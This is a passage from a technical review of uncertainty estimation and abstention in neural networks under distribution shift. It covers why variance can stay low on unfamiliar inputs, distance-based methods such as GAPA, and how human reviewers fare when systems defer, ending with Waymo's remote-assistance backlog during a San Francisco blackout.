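Interval coverage also varied with the type of shift. It averaged 46% on the five datasets where the test conditions lay outside the training range, and 81% on the engine and sensor data, where the inputs stayed in a similar range but their relation to the right answer changed.

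Average coverage can also look adequate when coverage is poor in one part of the data. Under the soft shift, the deep ensemble's intervals contained the true value 91% of the time on average but only 81% in its worst subgroup. For the concrete, yacht and ship data, the subgroups were ranges of the shift variable, so the worst results came from the conditions furthest from most of the training data.

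Tuning on the original data did not help under the hard shift. Settings that did better on held-out training data also tended to do better without a shift and under the soft shift, but under the hard shift there was almost no relation (rank correlation 0.04). Lawal and colleagues did not test CVP, whose scaling factors also come from held-out data, but their results give a reason to doubt that those factors would remain right outside the training range.

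### When the order is right but the variance is too small

Under the hard shift, the deep ensemble's networks disagreed too little, which made its intervals much too narrow. The interval widths were still useful, because the networks disagreed more where their errors were larger. On the median dataset, the rank correlation between interval width and error size was 0.65, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

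Suppose an ensemble gives standard deviations of 0.5, 1.5 and 2.5 for three predictions, and the actual errors are 2, 6 and 10. The standard deviations rank the errors correctly, but the 95% intervals extend only 1.0, 2.9 and 4.9 on each side, so none of them contains the true value.

If the system must withhold one of the three predictions, it will correctly withhold the one with the largest error. But suppose the developer used familiar data to set an uncertainty threshold of 3, expecting predictions below it to have errors of less than about 6. The system would give all three predictions, including the one with an error of 10. An ensemble can therefore help choose which cases to check first, even when a threshold set before the shift no longer works.

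A developer could instead have the system answer only the half of the new inputs with the lowest uncertainty. This requires only that the uncertainties rank the inputs correctly by error, but it does not limit the size of the errors. If every error has grown by a large factor, even the predictions for this half may be too inaccurate to use.

A developer who had correct answers for some of the shifted inputs could use them to estimate how much to enlarge the variance. In the example, multiplying every standard deviation by 4 would make them match the errors exactly. Lawal and colleagues suggest that such a correction might restore interval coverage for the ensemble, but they did not test it. They also did not test whether a correction based on the original data would work after the shift.

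The correlation of 0.65 is limited evidence that the uncertainty estimates can guide abstention. The mean across datasets was 0.52, so the estimates ranked inputs less well on some of them. The correlation also covers only shifted inputs. A system that receives both familiar and shifted inputs must also assign higher uncertainty to the shifted ones when their errors are larger, which the study did not measure. The study also did not plot risk-coverage curves for the ensemble.

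The boosted-tree and random-forest methods that predict the ends of an interval had a weaker correlation, about 0.2. Decision trees give a constant prediction beyond the last value at which they split the data. On the heating data, these methods gave buildings with 40% glazing the same predictions and intervals as similar buildings with 25%, and no more than 4% of their intervals contained the true value. Enlarging every interval by the same factor could cover more of the true values, but it would not show which predictions were worst.

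### Abstaining when no interval is justified

Weighted conformal prediction was the only method in the comparison that could abstain. Ordinary conformal prediction uses held-out examples to set the width of its prediction intervals. The weighted version gives more influence to examples that resemble the new inputs. To compute the weights, Lawal and colleagues trained a classifier to distinguish the training inputs from the new ones, which requires the new inputs but not their correct answers. The underlying predictions came from boosted trees, not a neural network.

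The new input has a weight $w(x)$ as well, because its own error is unknown. If this is more than 5% of the total weight, the held-out examples cannot justify any finite 95% interval. The method then returns an infinite interval, which the researchers count as an abstention:

$$\frac{w(x)}{w(x) + \sum_i w(x_i)} > 0.05$$

For instance, with 100 held-out examples of weight 1 each, the method abstains when the new input's weight is above about 5.3.

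| Data | Abstained, soft shift | Abstained, hard shift | Interval coverage on answered inputs, hard shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concrete | 26% | 97% | 67% |
| Heating load | 54% | 100% | – |
| Power plant | 0% | 95% | 93% |
| Yacht | 76% | 100% | – |
| Ship's turbine | 0% | 100% | – |
| Jet engine | 1% | 37% | 97% |
| Air sensor | 0% | 68% | 95% |

On average, the method abstained on 85% of the hard-shift inputs. It abstained on 98% for the five datasets whose test conditions lay outside the training range. Abstaining on these datasets is reasonable because the held-out examples contain no information about errors in the new range.

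The method answered few inputs, and on the concrete data a third of the intervals it gave missed the true value. This figure is uncertain because each run produced only about eight answers, but it shows that frequent abstention does not guarantee that the remaining answers are reliable.

The method also abstained often under the soft shift when few held-out examples resembled the new inputs. The effective sample size measures this:

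$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w(x_i)\right)^2}{\sum_i w(x_i)^2}$$

If 10 of 100 examples have a weight of 10 and the other 90 have a weight of 0.1, the effective sample size is only about 12. The effective sample size also averaged about 12 on the heating data, where the method abstained on 54% of the soft-shift inputs. Better estimates of the weights would not have helped. For six of the datasets, the researchers knew the exact weights for the soft shift, and using them raised the average abstention rate from 26% to 28%.

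In the engine and sensor data, a new fault or an aging sensor can change what the same readings mean, and a method that compares only the readings cannot detect this. Weighted conformal prediction answered 63% of the engine inputs and 32% of the sensor inputs. Its intervals contained the true value for 97% of the answered engine inputs and 95% of the answered sensor inputs, but its guarantee does not cover this type of shift, so the high coverage could have been luck.

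Such a change can also appear without warning in the sensor data. In one run, the deep ensemble's intervals contained the true value for at least 93% of held-out readings from before December, but for only 77% to 84% of readings from December to March.

### What these results imply for propagated variances

None of these regression tests used variances computed by propagating uncertainty through a network's layers. Lawal and colleagues sampled 100 networks for the Bayesian and dropout methods and trained five for the ensemble, then combined the outputs into one mean and variance. Gustafsson and colleagues used either a variance that the network predicts directly or the disagreement between five networks.

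The Bayesian and dropout results are relevant to propagation because a propagation method and a sampling method that use the same distribution over the weights estimate the same variance. If the intervals are too narrow because that distribution is wrong for the new conditions, faster or more accurate propagation would not fix them. Approximation errors could make the variance larger or smaller, but there is no reason to expect them to match the effect of a shift.

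The ensemble results are less informative about propagation, because separately trained networks can disagree in ways that a Gaussian around one network does not include. They are even less informative about SDP, which propagates input noise and does not measure disagreement between possible networks.

Petersen and colleagues tested SDP on the concrete, heating, power plant, yacht and ship datasets, but without a deliberate shift. SDP's 95% intervals contained the true value 91% to 94% of the time. When the researchers added the variance from a network that predicts noise in the answers, this rose to 94% or 95%. Most neural methods in Lawal and colleagues' comparison also had good interval coverage before the shift, so these figures do not show how SDP would perform on older concrete or at higher speeds.

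## Why the variance can stay low on unfamiliar inputs

A variance computed from input noise measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the input, but rejecting unfamiliar inputs requires a measure of novelty. If the output barely changes around an input unlike anything in the training data, the variance there will be low. The variance can also be high for an ordinary input near a class boundary, where the output changes quickly. Weight uncertainty is closer to a measure of novelty, but it can also stay low in regions with no training data.

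### New inputs that the network is not sensitive to

An image very unlike a digit could switch off most of the hidden units in a digit classifier if those units respond to strokes. Suppose the logit for "4" is $3h_1 + 0.5$ and the logit for "9" is $2h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are ReLU outputs. If the inputs to both ReLUs are well below zero, both output zero. The logits are then 0.5 and 0, and small noise changes neither of them. The propagated variance is therefore zero, which is the lowest possible uncertainty score.

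The pairwise score does no better, because dividing a gap of 0.5 by a standard deviation of almost zero gives a probability of almost 1 that "4" beats "9". Softmax is simpler but less confident here, and would give "4" only 62% if these were the only two classes. The propagation is still correct, since noise would not change the answer.

The second case is an input that activates the same features as a familiar one. For example, the letter Q looks like a 0 with a tail. If the tail's pixels have no net effect on the first layer, the hidden units have the same values as for the 0, and so do the logits, the Jacobian and any score computed from them. A first layer that reduces 784 pixels to 100 units is unaffected by at least 684 independent directions of change in the input. A wider first layer can preserve every difference, but later layers usually discard some, because a digit classifier has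 to ignore many differences between images of the same digit.

Uncertainty in the first layer's weights can raise the variance for the Q, because the tail may light pixels whose weights the training data don't determine, like the corner pixel earlier. If only the later layers have uncertain weights, the variance is the same for both images because those layers receive the same features. Uncertainty in the later layers also helps little when the hidden units are off, because an uncertain weight multiplied by zero adds no variance.

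### Far from the data, input noise gives full confidence

A ReLU network divides its input space into a finite number of regions and is affine within each one. Take an input $x$ and multiply it by a growing number $\alpha$. The regions are convex, so a straight path that leaves one can never return to it, and the path must eventually stay in a single region. From then on, the gap between two logits is

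$$g(\alpha x) = \alpha\, u\cdot x + c$$

where $u$ is the difference between the two classes' slopes and $c$ is a constant. Unless $u \cdot x$ happens to be zero, the gap grows without limit in one direction or the other.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, used this argument to prove that for almost every $x$, the softmax probability of some class approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows. The theorem requires only that no two classes have identical slopes within a region. They point out that neither a reject option on the output nor dividing the logits by a temperature will catch these inputs. A higher temperature only raises the $\alpha$ needed to reach the same confidence.

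Propagated input noise has the same problem. The Jacobian is constant in the last region, so with noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ in every input value, the gap's standard deviation stays at $\sigma\lVert u\rVert$. The pairwise probability for the leading class is

$$P(a>b) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\alpha\, u\cdot x + c}{\sigma\lVert u\rVert}\right)$$

which approaches 1 as $\alpha$ grows. Geometrically, the input is moving away from the boundary between the classes. A score based on the variance alone does not become more confident, but it does not rise either. If it is below the threshold when the path enters its last region, the system will accept every input further along. Cauchy noise only slows the approach to 1, because its scale is also constant.

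Transformers are not piecewise linear, but layer normalization should cause a similar problem. It divides out the overall size of a token's features, so the logits settle at fixed values as the input grows. It also shrinks a fixed amount of input noise as the features get larger, which pushes the propagated variance toward zero.

### Weight uncertainty limits confidence but may not remove it

Because an uncertain weight multiplies its input, the standard deviation of the gap grows in proportion to $\alpha$ far from the data, and so does the gap itself.

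The table uses a gap of $4\alpha - 2$. The standard deviation is 4 at every $\alpha$ for input noise and $4\alpha$ for weight uncertainty.

| $\alpha$ | Gap | Input noise: standard deviation | Input noise: confidence | Weight uncertainty: standard deviation | Weight uncertainty: confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 69% | 4 | 69% |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 93% | 8 | 77% |
| 5 | 18 | 4 | over 99.9% | 20 | 82% |
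| 100 | 398 | 4 | 100% | 400 | 84% |

With weight uncertainty, the confidence levels off at 84%. The raw variance is a better signal because it grows with $\alpha^2$ and will eventually exceed any threshold. Combining the variance with the gap into a single confidence score loses that signal.

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, proved that the limit is below 1 for two classes and Gaussian weights. Uncertainty in the last layer is enough. If that layer's weights have mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, then under a standard approximation for averaging over the weights,

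$$\lim_{\alpha\to\infty} \text{confidence} \le \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}, \qquad t = \frac{\lVert\mu\rVert}{\sqrt{\tfrac{\pi}{8}\,\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)}}$$

where $\lambda_{\min}(\Sigma)$ is the variance in the direction that the data determine best. The bound can be very loose. If $\mu$ has length 5 and the smallest variance is 1, it only guarantees a confidence below 99.97%, and a smaller variance weakens the guarantee further.

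Kristiadi and colleagues also tested networks with more than two classes on images of random noise multiplied by 2,000. The table gives the average confidence for an ordinary network and for two Laplace approximations, one with uncertain weights only in the last layer and one with uncertain weights in every layer.

| Training data | Ordinary network | Last layer uncertain | All layers uncertain | Even guess |
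|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 100.0% | 99.9% | 55.6% | 10% |
| CIFAR-10 | 98.7% | 17.4% | 61.8% | 10% |
| House numbers | 98.7% | 27.5% | 62.4% | 10% |
| CIFAR-100 | 99.5% | 5.9% | 37.1% | 1% |

Last-layer uncertainty worked well on three datasets but failed on the digits. The AUROC for separating digits from scaled noise was 9.6%, which means the network was usually more confident about the noise than about real digits. A wider prior on the weights would lower confidence on inputs far from the training data, but it would also lower it on familiar images.

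A follow-up, Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence*, traces the remaining confidence to the finite number of hidden units. Beyond a certain distance, no new units switch on. Suppose instead that there were infinitely many ReLUs, with switching points $c$ spread evenly along a line and independent output weights. At a point $x$, all the units with $c < x$ are on, and their contributions to the variance add up to

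$$\int_0^x (x-c)^2\,dc = \frac{x^3}{3}$$

The variance now grows with the cube of the distance, so the standard deviation grows faster than the gap. If the standard deviation in the earlier example were $4\alpha^{1.5}$, confidence at $\alpha = 100$ would be 54% and would approach 50% further out.

Kristiadi and colleagues get this effect without an infinite network by adding a Gaussian process with zero mean and cubic variance to the output of a trained Bayesian network. The added variance is negligible near the data, and the mean output does not change. They prove that confidence far from the data then falls to $1/C$, which is an even guess among $C$ classes.

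### Averaging several networks

Ulmer and Cinà (2020), in *Know Your Limits*, extended the scaling argument to uncertainty measures that combine several networks, such as the members of an ensemble or the networks that dropout produces. Their proof increases one feature, such as a patient's blood pressure, and leaves the rest unchanged:

1. Each network eventually stays in one affine region.
2. If every logit has a nonzero slope with respect to that feature, every logit goes to plus or minus infinity.
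3. The softmax function saturates, so each network's probabilities stop changing.
4. Any average of those probabilities also stops changing, as do the uncertainty measures computed from them.

The theorem covers the maximum softmax probability, the variance of the class probabilities across networks, the entropy of the averaged prediction, and mutual information. It applies to a finite set of ReLU networks and requires the matrix of slopes in each network's last region to have no zero entries. This condition can fail when a decision boundary runs parallel to the feature being increased. In one two-dimensional example, the matrix had a zero entry at about 6% of the plotted points. Ulmer and Cinà leave open whether the result extends to GELUs.

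The theorem proves that the uncertainty settles at a fixed value, which need not be low. If the predictions of three networks in an ensemble of five approach 100% for class A and those of the other two approach 100% for class B, the averaged probabilities approach 60% and 40%, and the system can still abstain. If all five predictions approach 100% for class A, they agree completely however far away the input is. An ensemble can therefore detect a distant input only if its members' predictions happen to differ there.

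Most propagated scores are outside the theorem, although the scaling argument still determines how they behave in a ReLU network.

| Score | As the input grows | Covered by the theorem |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence of one network | Settles, usually at 100% | Yes |
| Confidence averaged over several sampled networks | Settles at a level that depends on their disagreement | Yes |
| Output variance from input noise | Constant | No |
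| Pairwise confidence from input noise | Approaches 100% | No |
| Logit variance from weight uncertainty | Generally grows without limit | No |
| Confidence averaged over a Gaussian for the logits, from weight uncertainty | Settles below 100% | No |

The last row describes the linearized calculation. It is outside the theorem because a Gaussian over the weights includes infinitely many networks.

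### Gaps between clusters of data

An input can also be unfamiliar because it lies between groups of training examples. The weight distributions of large networks are usually factorized, meaning the weights are assumed to be independent. This can prevent the variance from rising between the groups.

Consider training data with $x$ below −1 or above 1, and a network with fixed hidden units and three uncertain output weights:

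$$f(x) = w_1\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x+1) + w_2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x) + w_3\,\mathrm{ReLU}(x-1)$$

If the weights change together by $t$, $-2t$ and $t$, the function changes by a triangular bump between −1 and 1 and stays the same elsewhere. At $x=2$, for example, the change is $3t - 4t + t = 0$. The data don't constrain $t$, so it would have a large variance under a good posterior. The output would then be uncertain in the gap but not at the data.

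Independent weights cannot give a higher output variance in the gap at $x=0$ than at the data at $x=2$. If the weight variances are $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$, the output variance is $v_1$ at $x=0$ and $9v_1 + 4v_2 + v_3$ at $x=2$, which is at least nine times as large for any values of the weight variances. Training that fits the data at $x=2$ with low variance therefore makes the variance even lower at $x=0$, where there is no training data.

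Foong, Burt and colleagues (2019), in *On the Expressiveness of Approximate Inference in Bayesian Neural Networks*, proved general versions of this result for networks with one hidden ReLU layer. With fixed hidden units and independent output weights, the variance is

$$\mathrm{Var}[f(x)] = \sum_i \mathrm{Var}[w_i]\,\mathrm{ReLU}(a_i(x))^2 + \mathrm{Var}[b]$$

where $a_i(x)$ is the input to unit $i$ and $b$ is the output bias. Each term is convex, so the sum is too, and a convex function cannot rise between two low points and then fall again. This covers dropout when the inputs themselves are never dropped. For a factorized Gaussian over all the weights, the result is slightly weaker. On a line through the origin, the variance at a point between two others, and closer to the origin than both, is at most the sum of their variances. If the variance is 0.01 at each of two clusters on opposite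 sides of the origin, it can be at most 0.02 in the part of the gap nearest the origin.

The limitation comes from the approximation rather than from Bayesian neural networks themselves. Foong and colleagues ran a slow sampling method that closely matches the true posterior, and its variance was much larger in the gap between training points than at the points themselves.

Two hidden layers remove the mathematical obstacle, because both dropout and a factorized Gaussian can then come arbitrarily close to any continuous mean and variance. But training rarely produced such a solution. The standard deviations between the clusters were often about ten times too small, and adding layers did not help. Even when the researchers started from a distribution with high variance between the clusters, further training removed it, so the training objective is partly responsible.

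Another experiment tested whether the variance could identify the most useful inputs to train on. It started with five measurements from a ship's propulsion system, then added the remaining measurement with the highest variance, 50 times in all. For a network with one hidden layer and a factorized Gaussian over its weights, the final error was 0.94, on a scale where always predicting the average gives about 1. Adding measurements at random gave 0.15. The variance was higher in the outer clusters of data, so the procedure chose points there rather than in the middle clusters. With a Gaussian process, the same procedure reduced the error from 0.12 to 0.04.

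Keeping the dependencies between weights helps. In an earlier paper, *'In-Between' Uncertainty in Bayesian Neural Networks*, Foong, Li and colleagues (2019) created gaps in real datasets by sorting the examples by one feature and holding out the middle third for testing. On the heating and ship data, the factorized Gaussian failed about as badly as a network with no weight uncertainty. A linearized Laplace approximation with a full covariance matrix avoided such failures on every dataset. But inverting that matrix takes time proportional to the cube of the number of weights, so the method is practical only for small networks.

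Propagation cannot restore dependencies between weights that the weight distribution leaves out. For large networks, CVP and Streamlining use factorized posteriors, which omit these dependencies. The one-layer theorems do not apply to networks this deep, but the experiments with deeper networks are a reason to test both methods on inputs in gaps between training data as well as on more distant inputs.

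### Real inputs are rarely infinitely far away

The scaling results describe a limit that few inputs approach. Pixel values have a maximum, so, as Hein and colleagues note, their theorem does not directly apply to images. The limit is more relevant to measurements without a fixed range. For example, if someone enters a weight in grams where a model expects kilograms, the value is 1,000 times too large.

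Weight uncertainty made much less difference on real images than on scaled noise. In Kristiadi and colleagues' tests, the AUROC for telling digits from EMNIST images (the source of the letters in Petersen and colleagues' test) was 89.2% for an ordinary network, 92.0% with an uncertain last layer, and 89.6% with uncertainty in every layer. For CIFAR-10 against house numbers, the ordinary network reached 95.8% and the best Bayesian version 96.4%. A guarantee about the limit is therefore little help in predicting performance at ordinary distances.

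The cubic variance has the same difficulty because it is designed to be negligible near the data. To make it useful at ordinary distances, Kristiadi and colleagues also applied it to the network's hidden features, where an unfamiliar image may be further from the training data than it is in pixel space. They tuned the size of the added variance either on familiar images alone or on familiar images and synthetic noise. The table shows the percentage of unfamiliar images that pass a threshold set to accept 95% of familiar ones, averaged over five unfamiliar datasets.

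| Training data | Ordinary network | Deep ensemble | Last-layer Laplace | Cubic variance added | Cubic variance, also tuned on noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 28.2% | 23.0% | 24.8% | 3.9% | 3.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | 38.9% | 51.0% | 29.8% | 29.6% | 24.2% |
| House numbers | 17.8% | 11.3% | 15.7% | 13.8% | 9.6% |
| CIFAR-100 | 72.2% | 74.7% | 69.5% | 65.8% | 63.0% |

The improvement was large for digits but close to zero for CIFAR-10 without the noise images. Tuning on noise detected more unfamiliar images but slightly worsened calibration on familiar ones. The researchers expected some trade-off because unfamiliar images are often close to the training data. One scaling factor per layer can't give high variance to an outlier and low variance to a familiar image near it.

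Hein and colleagues instead propose training the network on noise images along with the real ones and penalizing any confident prediction on the noise. In a stronger version, they search around each noise image for the input on which the network is most confident and penalize its confidence there. This can lower confidence within the normal range of pixel values, but the developer has to decide in advance what the unfamiliar images will look like.

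### Tying the variance to distance

A more direct remedy is to make the variance depend on how far an input is from the training data. Hein and colleagues prove that radial basis function networks behave this way. Their logits are sums of terms such as $e^{-\gamma\lVert x-x_i\rVert^2}$, where $x_i$ is a training example. Far from the data, these terms approach zero, so the logits become nearly equal and the network assigns each class nearly the same probability.

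Gaussian process activations (GAPA), the method introduced in *Activation-Space Uncertainty Quantification for Pretrained Networks*, add a similar dependence on distance to a network that someone has already trained:

1. Run the training inputs through the network once and store the values $z$ that enter the activation functions at one or more chosen layers.
2. Group the stored values into clusters and keep only the cluster centers.
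3. For a new input, find the 50 centers nearest to its own $z$.
4. Use a Gaussian process to compute a variance for each unit, which is low near these centers and high far from them.
5. Propagate the variances to the output, using diagonal propagation and local linearization.

The similarity between two sets of values is $k(z,z') = c^2 e^{-\lVert z-z'\rVert^2/(2\ell^2)}$, where $c^2$ is the largest possible variance and $\ell$ is a length scale. The method sets both from statistics of the stored values, without labels or further training. With only one center, at distance $d$, and no noise term, the variance is

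$$v = c^2\left(1-e^{-d^2/\ell^2}\right)$$

This is zero at the center, 63% of $c^2$ at a distance of $\ell$, and 98% at $2\ell$.

The Gaussian process uses the original activation function as its prior mean. The stored examples lie exactly on that function, so fitting them doesn't change the mean. The network's mean outputs therefore stay the same, and GAPA only adds a variance.

The table gives the AUROC between familiar and unfamiliar images. For the first two rows, the score is the entropy of the prediction.

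| Familiar and unfamiliar images | Ordinary network | GAPA | Best other method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digits and clothing | 91.9% | 96.3% | 97.1% |
| Clothing and digits | 84.6% | 94.1% | 93.7% |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers, ResNet-44 | 88.5% | 93.1% | 92.8% |
| CIFAR-10 and house numbers, ResNet-56 | 92.4% | 95.3% | 96.0% |

GAPA was close to the best competing method in every row, and its main advantage was speed. On the ResNet-56, it processed the test images in 3.3 seconds, while the best competitor, a form of the Laplace approximation, took 364 seconds. When the score was mutual information, GAPA had the highest AUROC in both tests with digits and clothing, at 97.6% and 99.3%. Digits and clothing look very different, so the results don't show how well GAPA would separate digits from letters.

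GAPA treats an input as unfamiliar when it is far from the stored examples, which may cover only part of what a network has learned. In a test with the language model LLaMA-3.2-3B, the researchers stored activations from Wikipedia text and used GAPA to distinguish other Wikipedia passages from general web text. With at least about 1,000 centers, GAPA did better than any rescaling of the model's logits by a single number could, but the researchers acknowledge that the model had probably seen web text in training. Storing more examples takes more memory, which they name as the main limitation.

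The scaling argument also applies to GAPA. Each unit's variance cannot exceed $c^2$, so as the input to a ReLU network is scaled up, the output variance levels off while the gap between class scores keeps growing. A confidence score that combines the two will still approach 100%. The variance alone can still be a useful warning, unless the input deactivates later units and so eliminates the propagated variance.

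### What distance misses

Distance is also a poor substitute for confidence on familiar data. *ShiftGuard* (Gogulapati, 2026) compared the two for detecting a ResNet-18's errors on ordinary CIFAR-10 images, with distance measured from an image's features to the average features of its predicted class. A third score combined this distance with maximum softmax probability and entropy, using logistic regression fitted on 1,000 held-out images.

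| Score | AUROC for errors | Errors among the 5,000 most trusted images | Coverage with a certified error rate of at most 5% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 92.3% | 8 | 84.8% |
| Distance | 82.2% | 48 | 62.0% |
| All three signals | 88.1% | 34 | 80.6% |

Adding distance made the ranking worse, particularly among the most trusted predictions. With 250 calibration images instead of 1,000, neither score that used distance gave a certified 5% error rate at any coverage, while softmax still gave about 71% coverage.

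The experiment used one trained network and a simple distance, and it included no unfamiliar images, which are what distance is meant to detect. The result is still plausible for ordinary errors. The network most often confused cats and dogs, and a dog that looks like a cat may have features close to those of an average cat. Confidence is better suited than distance to such ambiguous images.

The combined score also learned its weights from familiar images, which contain no examples of the errors that distance might catch. A system could instead apply a separate threshold to each score and abstain if either is too high. If each threshold accepts 95% of familiar inputs, the system will still answer at least 90% of them, and the distance will not change how confidence ranks the inputs it answers.

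Measuring distance to a class average can also miss unfamiliar inputs. Some people write a 7 with a crossbar and some without, so the features of 7s may form two clusters. The class average then lies between them, where there may be no real 7s, and a strange shape with those features would look typical. GAPA avoids this mistake by comparing an input with its nearest training examples.

Feature distance cannot separate a Q from a 0 if the network gives both the same features. It also cannot detect a change in what familiar readings mean, as with the aging air sensor. A distance threshold can also reject inputs that the network labels correctly. For example, a photograph of a dog against an unusual background may be far from every training image.

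## Limits in safety-critical use

A threshold loose enough for the model to answer most in-distribution inputs will usually let it answer some out-of-distribution inputs too. The share of answers given to out-of-distribution inputs depends on how often those inputs arrive, which the developer cannot control. Even when the model correctly refuses to answer, the refusal prevents harm only if what happens next is safe.

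### The same threshold with a different mix of inputs

Consider a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar inputs and 30% of unfamiliar ones. If a share $\pi$ of all inputs is unfamiliar, the unfamiliar share of the answers is

$$\frac{0.30\,\pi}{0.95\,(1-\pi) + 0.30\,\pi}$$

| Unfamiliar share of inputs | Unfamiliar share of answers | Refusals per 1,000 inputs | Unfamiliar share of refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
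| 1% | 0.3% | 57 | 12% |
| 10% | 3.4% | 115 | 61% |
| 50% | 24% | 375 | 93% |
| 90% | 74% | 635 | 99% |

The network and the threshold are the same in every row. If a hospital's new scanner starts producing half of its images, the system could move from the first row to the third in a day. If every answer to an unfamiliar input is wrong, as when letters are mixed in with digits, almost a quarter of the answers it gives would then be wrong. Refusals would also rise more than sixfold, and a person or another system would have to handle them.

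### What takes over after a refusal

When a model abstains on a medical image, there is usually time for a clinician to review it, but a drone in flight needs a new command many times a second, so its fallback has to be automatic and immediately available.

Loquercio, Segu and Scaramuzza (2019), in *A General Framework for Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning*, built such a fallback for a simulated drone with four rotors. They combined propagated input noise with dropout sampling, so each of $T$ runs gives an output mean $\mu_t$ and a propagated variance $v_t$. The total variance is

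$$\sigma^2_{\text{tot}} = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[v_t + (\mu_t-\bar\mu)^2\right]$$

where $\bar\mu$ is the average of the means. The first term comes from sensor noise and the second from disagreement between runs.

The drone's controller used a standard physics model that leaves out effects such as air drag, and a small network predicted corrections to it. When the uncertainty was more than five times its average on held-out data, the controller used the physics model alone. The table gives the tracking error on two flight paths that were not in the training data.

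| Controller | Circle | Figure eight |
|---|---|---|
| Physics model alone | 0.271 | 0.299 |
| Network corrections at all times | 0.086 | 0.255 |
| Network corrections unless uncertain | 0.084 | 0.234 |

Abstaining reduced the error by 2% on the circle and 8% on the figure eight. The fallback, the physics model alone, is always available but not very accurate. Its error on the circle was more than three times that of the corrected model, so a shift that kept the uncertainty high would make the drone fly much less precisely.

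A safety-critical system also needs uncertainty estimates in time to act on them. Loquercio and colleagues could compute about 10 estimates per second, using 20 samples for each, for a larger network that predicts steering angles from camera images. A car at 50 km/h travels 1.4 meters between estimates at that rate, which is a practical reason to prefer a method that needs only one pass.

### Referring Pap smear images to a clinician

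Albzour and Lam's study of cervical cells shows how referral might work when there is time for a person to decide. The system would classify images with high confidence scores and send the rest to a cytopathologist, a doctor who examines cells. The confidence score is the highest class probability, not a variance.

The table compares the better of the researchers' two networks with the average of both on all 917 images (675 abnormal and 242 normal). The researchers always tested on images held out from training and calibrated the probabilities on a separate set.

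| | Single network | Average of two |
|---|---|---|
| Images referred to avoid every error | 81.7% | 27.2% |
| Errors without referral | 31 | 25 |
| Abnormal cells labelled normal | 10 | 14 |
| Normal cells labelled abnormal | 21 | 11 |

With the averaged network, a clinician would review about 249 images to catch 25 errors, and the network would have been right about the other 224. The images the network answers contain no errors only because the researchers used the correct labels to locate the first error. A hospital would have to set its threshold before seeing new images. Albzour and Lam warn against treating this setting as clinically validated.

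The referral rate may also be very different in practice, because almost three quarters of the cells in the dataset are abnormal, whereas most samples in a screening program are normal. The test included no unfamiliar images, such as cells stained differently by another laboratory, and no clinicians took part.

A score can take into account that missing abnormal cells is the more harmful error. In Toure and Stephens' tests on retinal photographs, a score that measured uncertainty only about the serious grades of disease reduced the risk of missing serious disease by 56% compared with scores based on variance.

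### How people decide once the system has abstained

If a system has coverage $c$ and selective risk $r$, and reviewers get a share $h$ of the refused cases wrong, the error rate of the whole process is

$$c\,r + (1-c)\,h$$

A network that is wrong on 6% of all cases, but on only 2% of the 80% it is most confident about, must be wrong on 22% of the remaining cases. Referring those cases to reviewers reduces errors only if the reviewers are wrong on fewer than 22% of them. The overall error rate falls to 3.6% if the reviewers are wrong on 10% of the referred cases, and rises to 7.6% if they are wrong on 30%.

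The reviewers' usual error rate is a poor estimate of $h$, because cases that are hard for a network are often hard for people too. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) asked 198 people whether photographs from wildlife cameras contained an animal. A classifier had deferred on all 80 photographs, and the researchers chose them so that it was right about half. Without any message from the system, people were right 58.4% of the time. On the photographs that the classifier got wrong, they did little better than chance.

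Telling people that the system had deferred raised their accuracy to 61.9%, perhaps because they looked more carefully. Showing them the classifier's prediction lowered their accuracy, which fell to 41.9% when the prediction was wrong and they weren't told about the deferral. A system that abstains should therefore probably not show its prediction.

Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) found a less encouraging response among clinicians in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. They gave 259 clinicians written cases of patients with acute respiratory failure. Each patient could have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic lung disease, or any combination of these, and each condition has its own treatment. The clinicians handled three cases without AI and then six with it. One group saw every prediction. For the other group, the system withheld all its wrong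 predictions and a few correct ones, and displayed a message that it was deferring to the clinician. The table covers only the decisions where the system's prediction was wrong or withheld.

| | No AI | All predictions shown | Predictions withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

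Abstention prevented the increase in unneeded treatments but not the increase in missed ones. Clinicians may have read a withheld prediction as a sign that the patient did not have the condition, even though they had confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The system still showed its predictions for the other conditions, which may have drawn clinicians' attention to those conditions instead. The wildlife study had only one question per photograph, so neither problem could arise.

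The cases without AI always came first, so fatigue could explain some of the difference. Prior experience with AI tools may also matter. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used them and by 2 points among those who had, but Jabbour and colleagues did not test this difference for significance. They also used the correct diagnoses to decide which predictions to withhold. A real uncertainty score would withhold more correct predictions and show some wrong ones.

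### When the refusals arrive all at once

A distribution shift can send many cases to reviewers at once. On December 20, 2025, a power failure in San Francisco turned off traffic lights across almost a third of the city. Waymo's driverless cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but they sometimes request confirmation from a remote worker that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the reply. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark intersections that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog.

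In a later filing with the state regulator, Waymo (2026) reported that 829 of its cars operated in the affected area. At about 5 p.m., requests rose well above normal and replies slowed. Some cars stood still at intersections while waiting for replies, and Waymo suspended service about an hour later. Between noon and 11 p.m., its cars made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the area, though not all at dark traffic lights.

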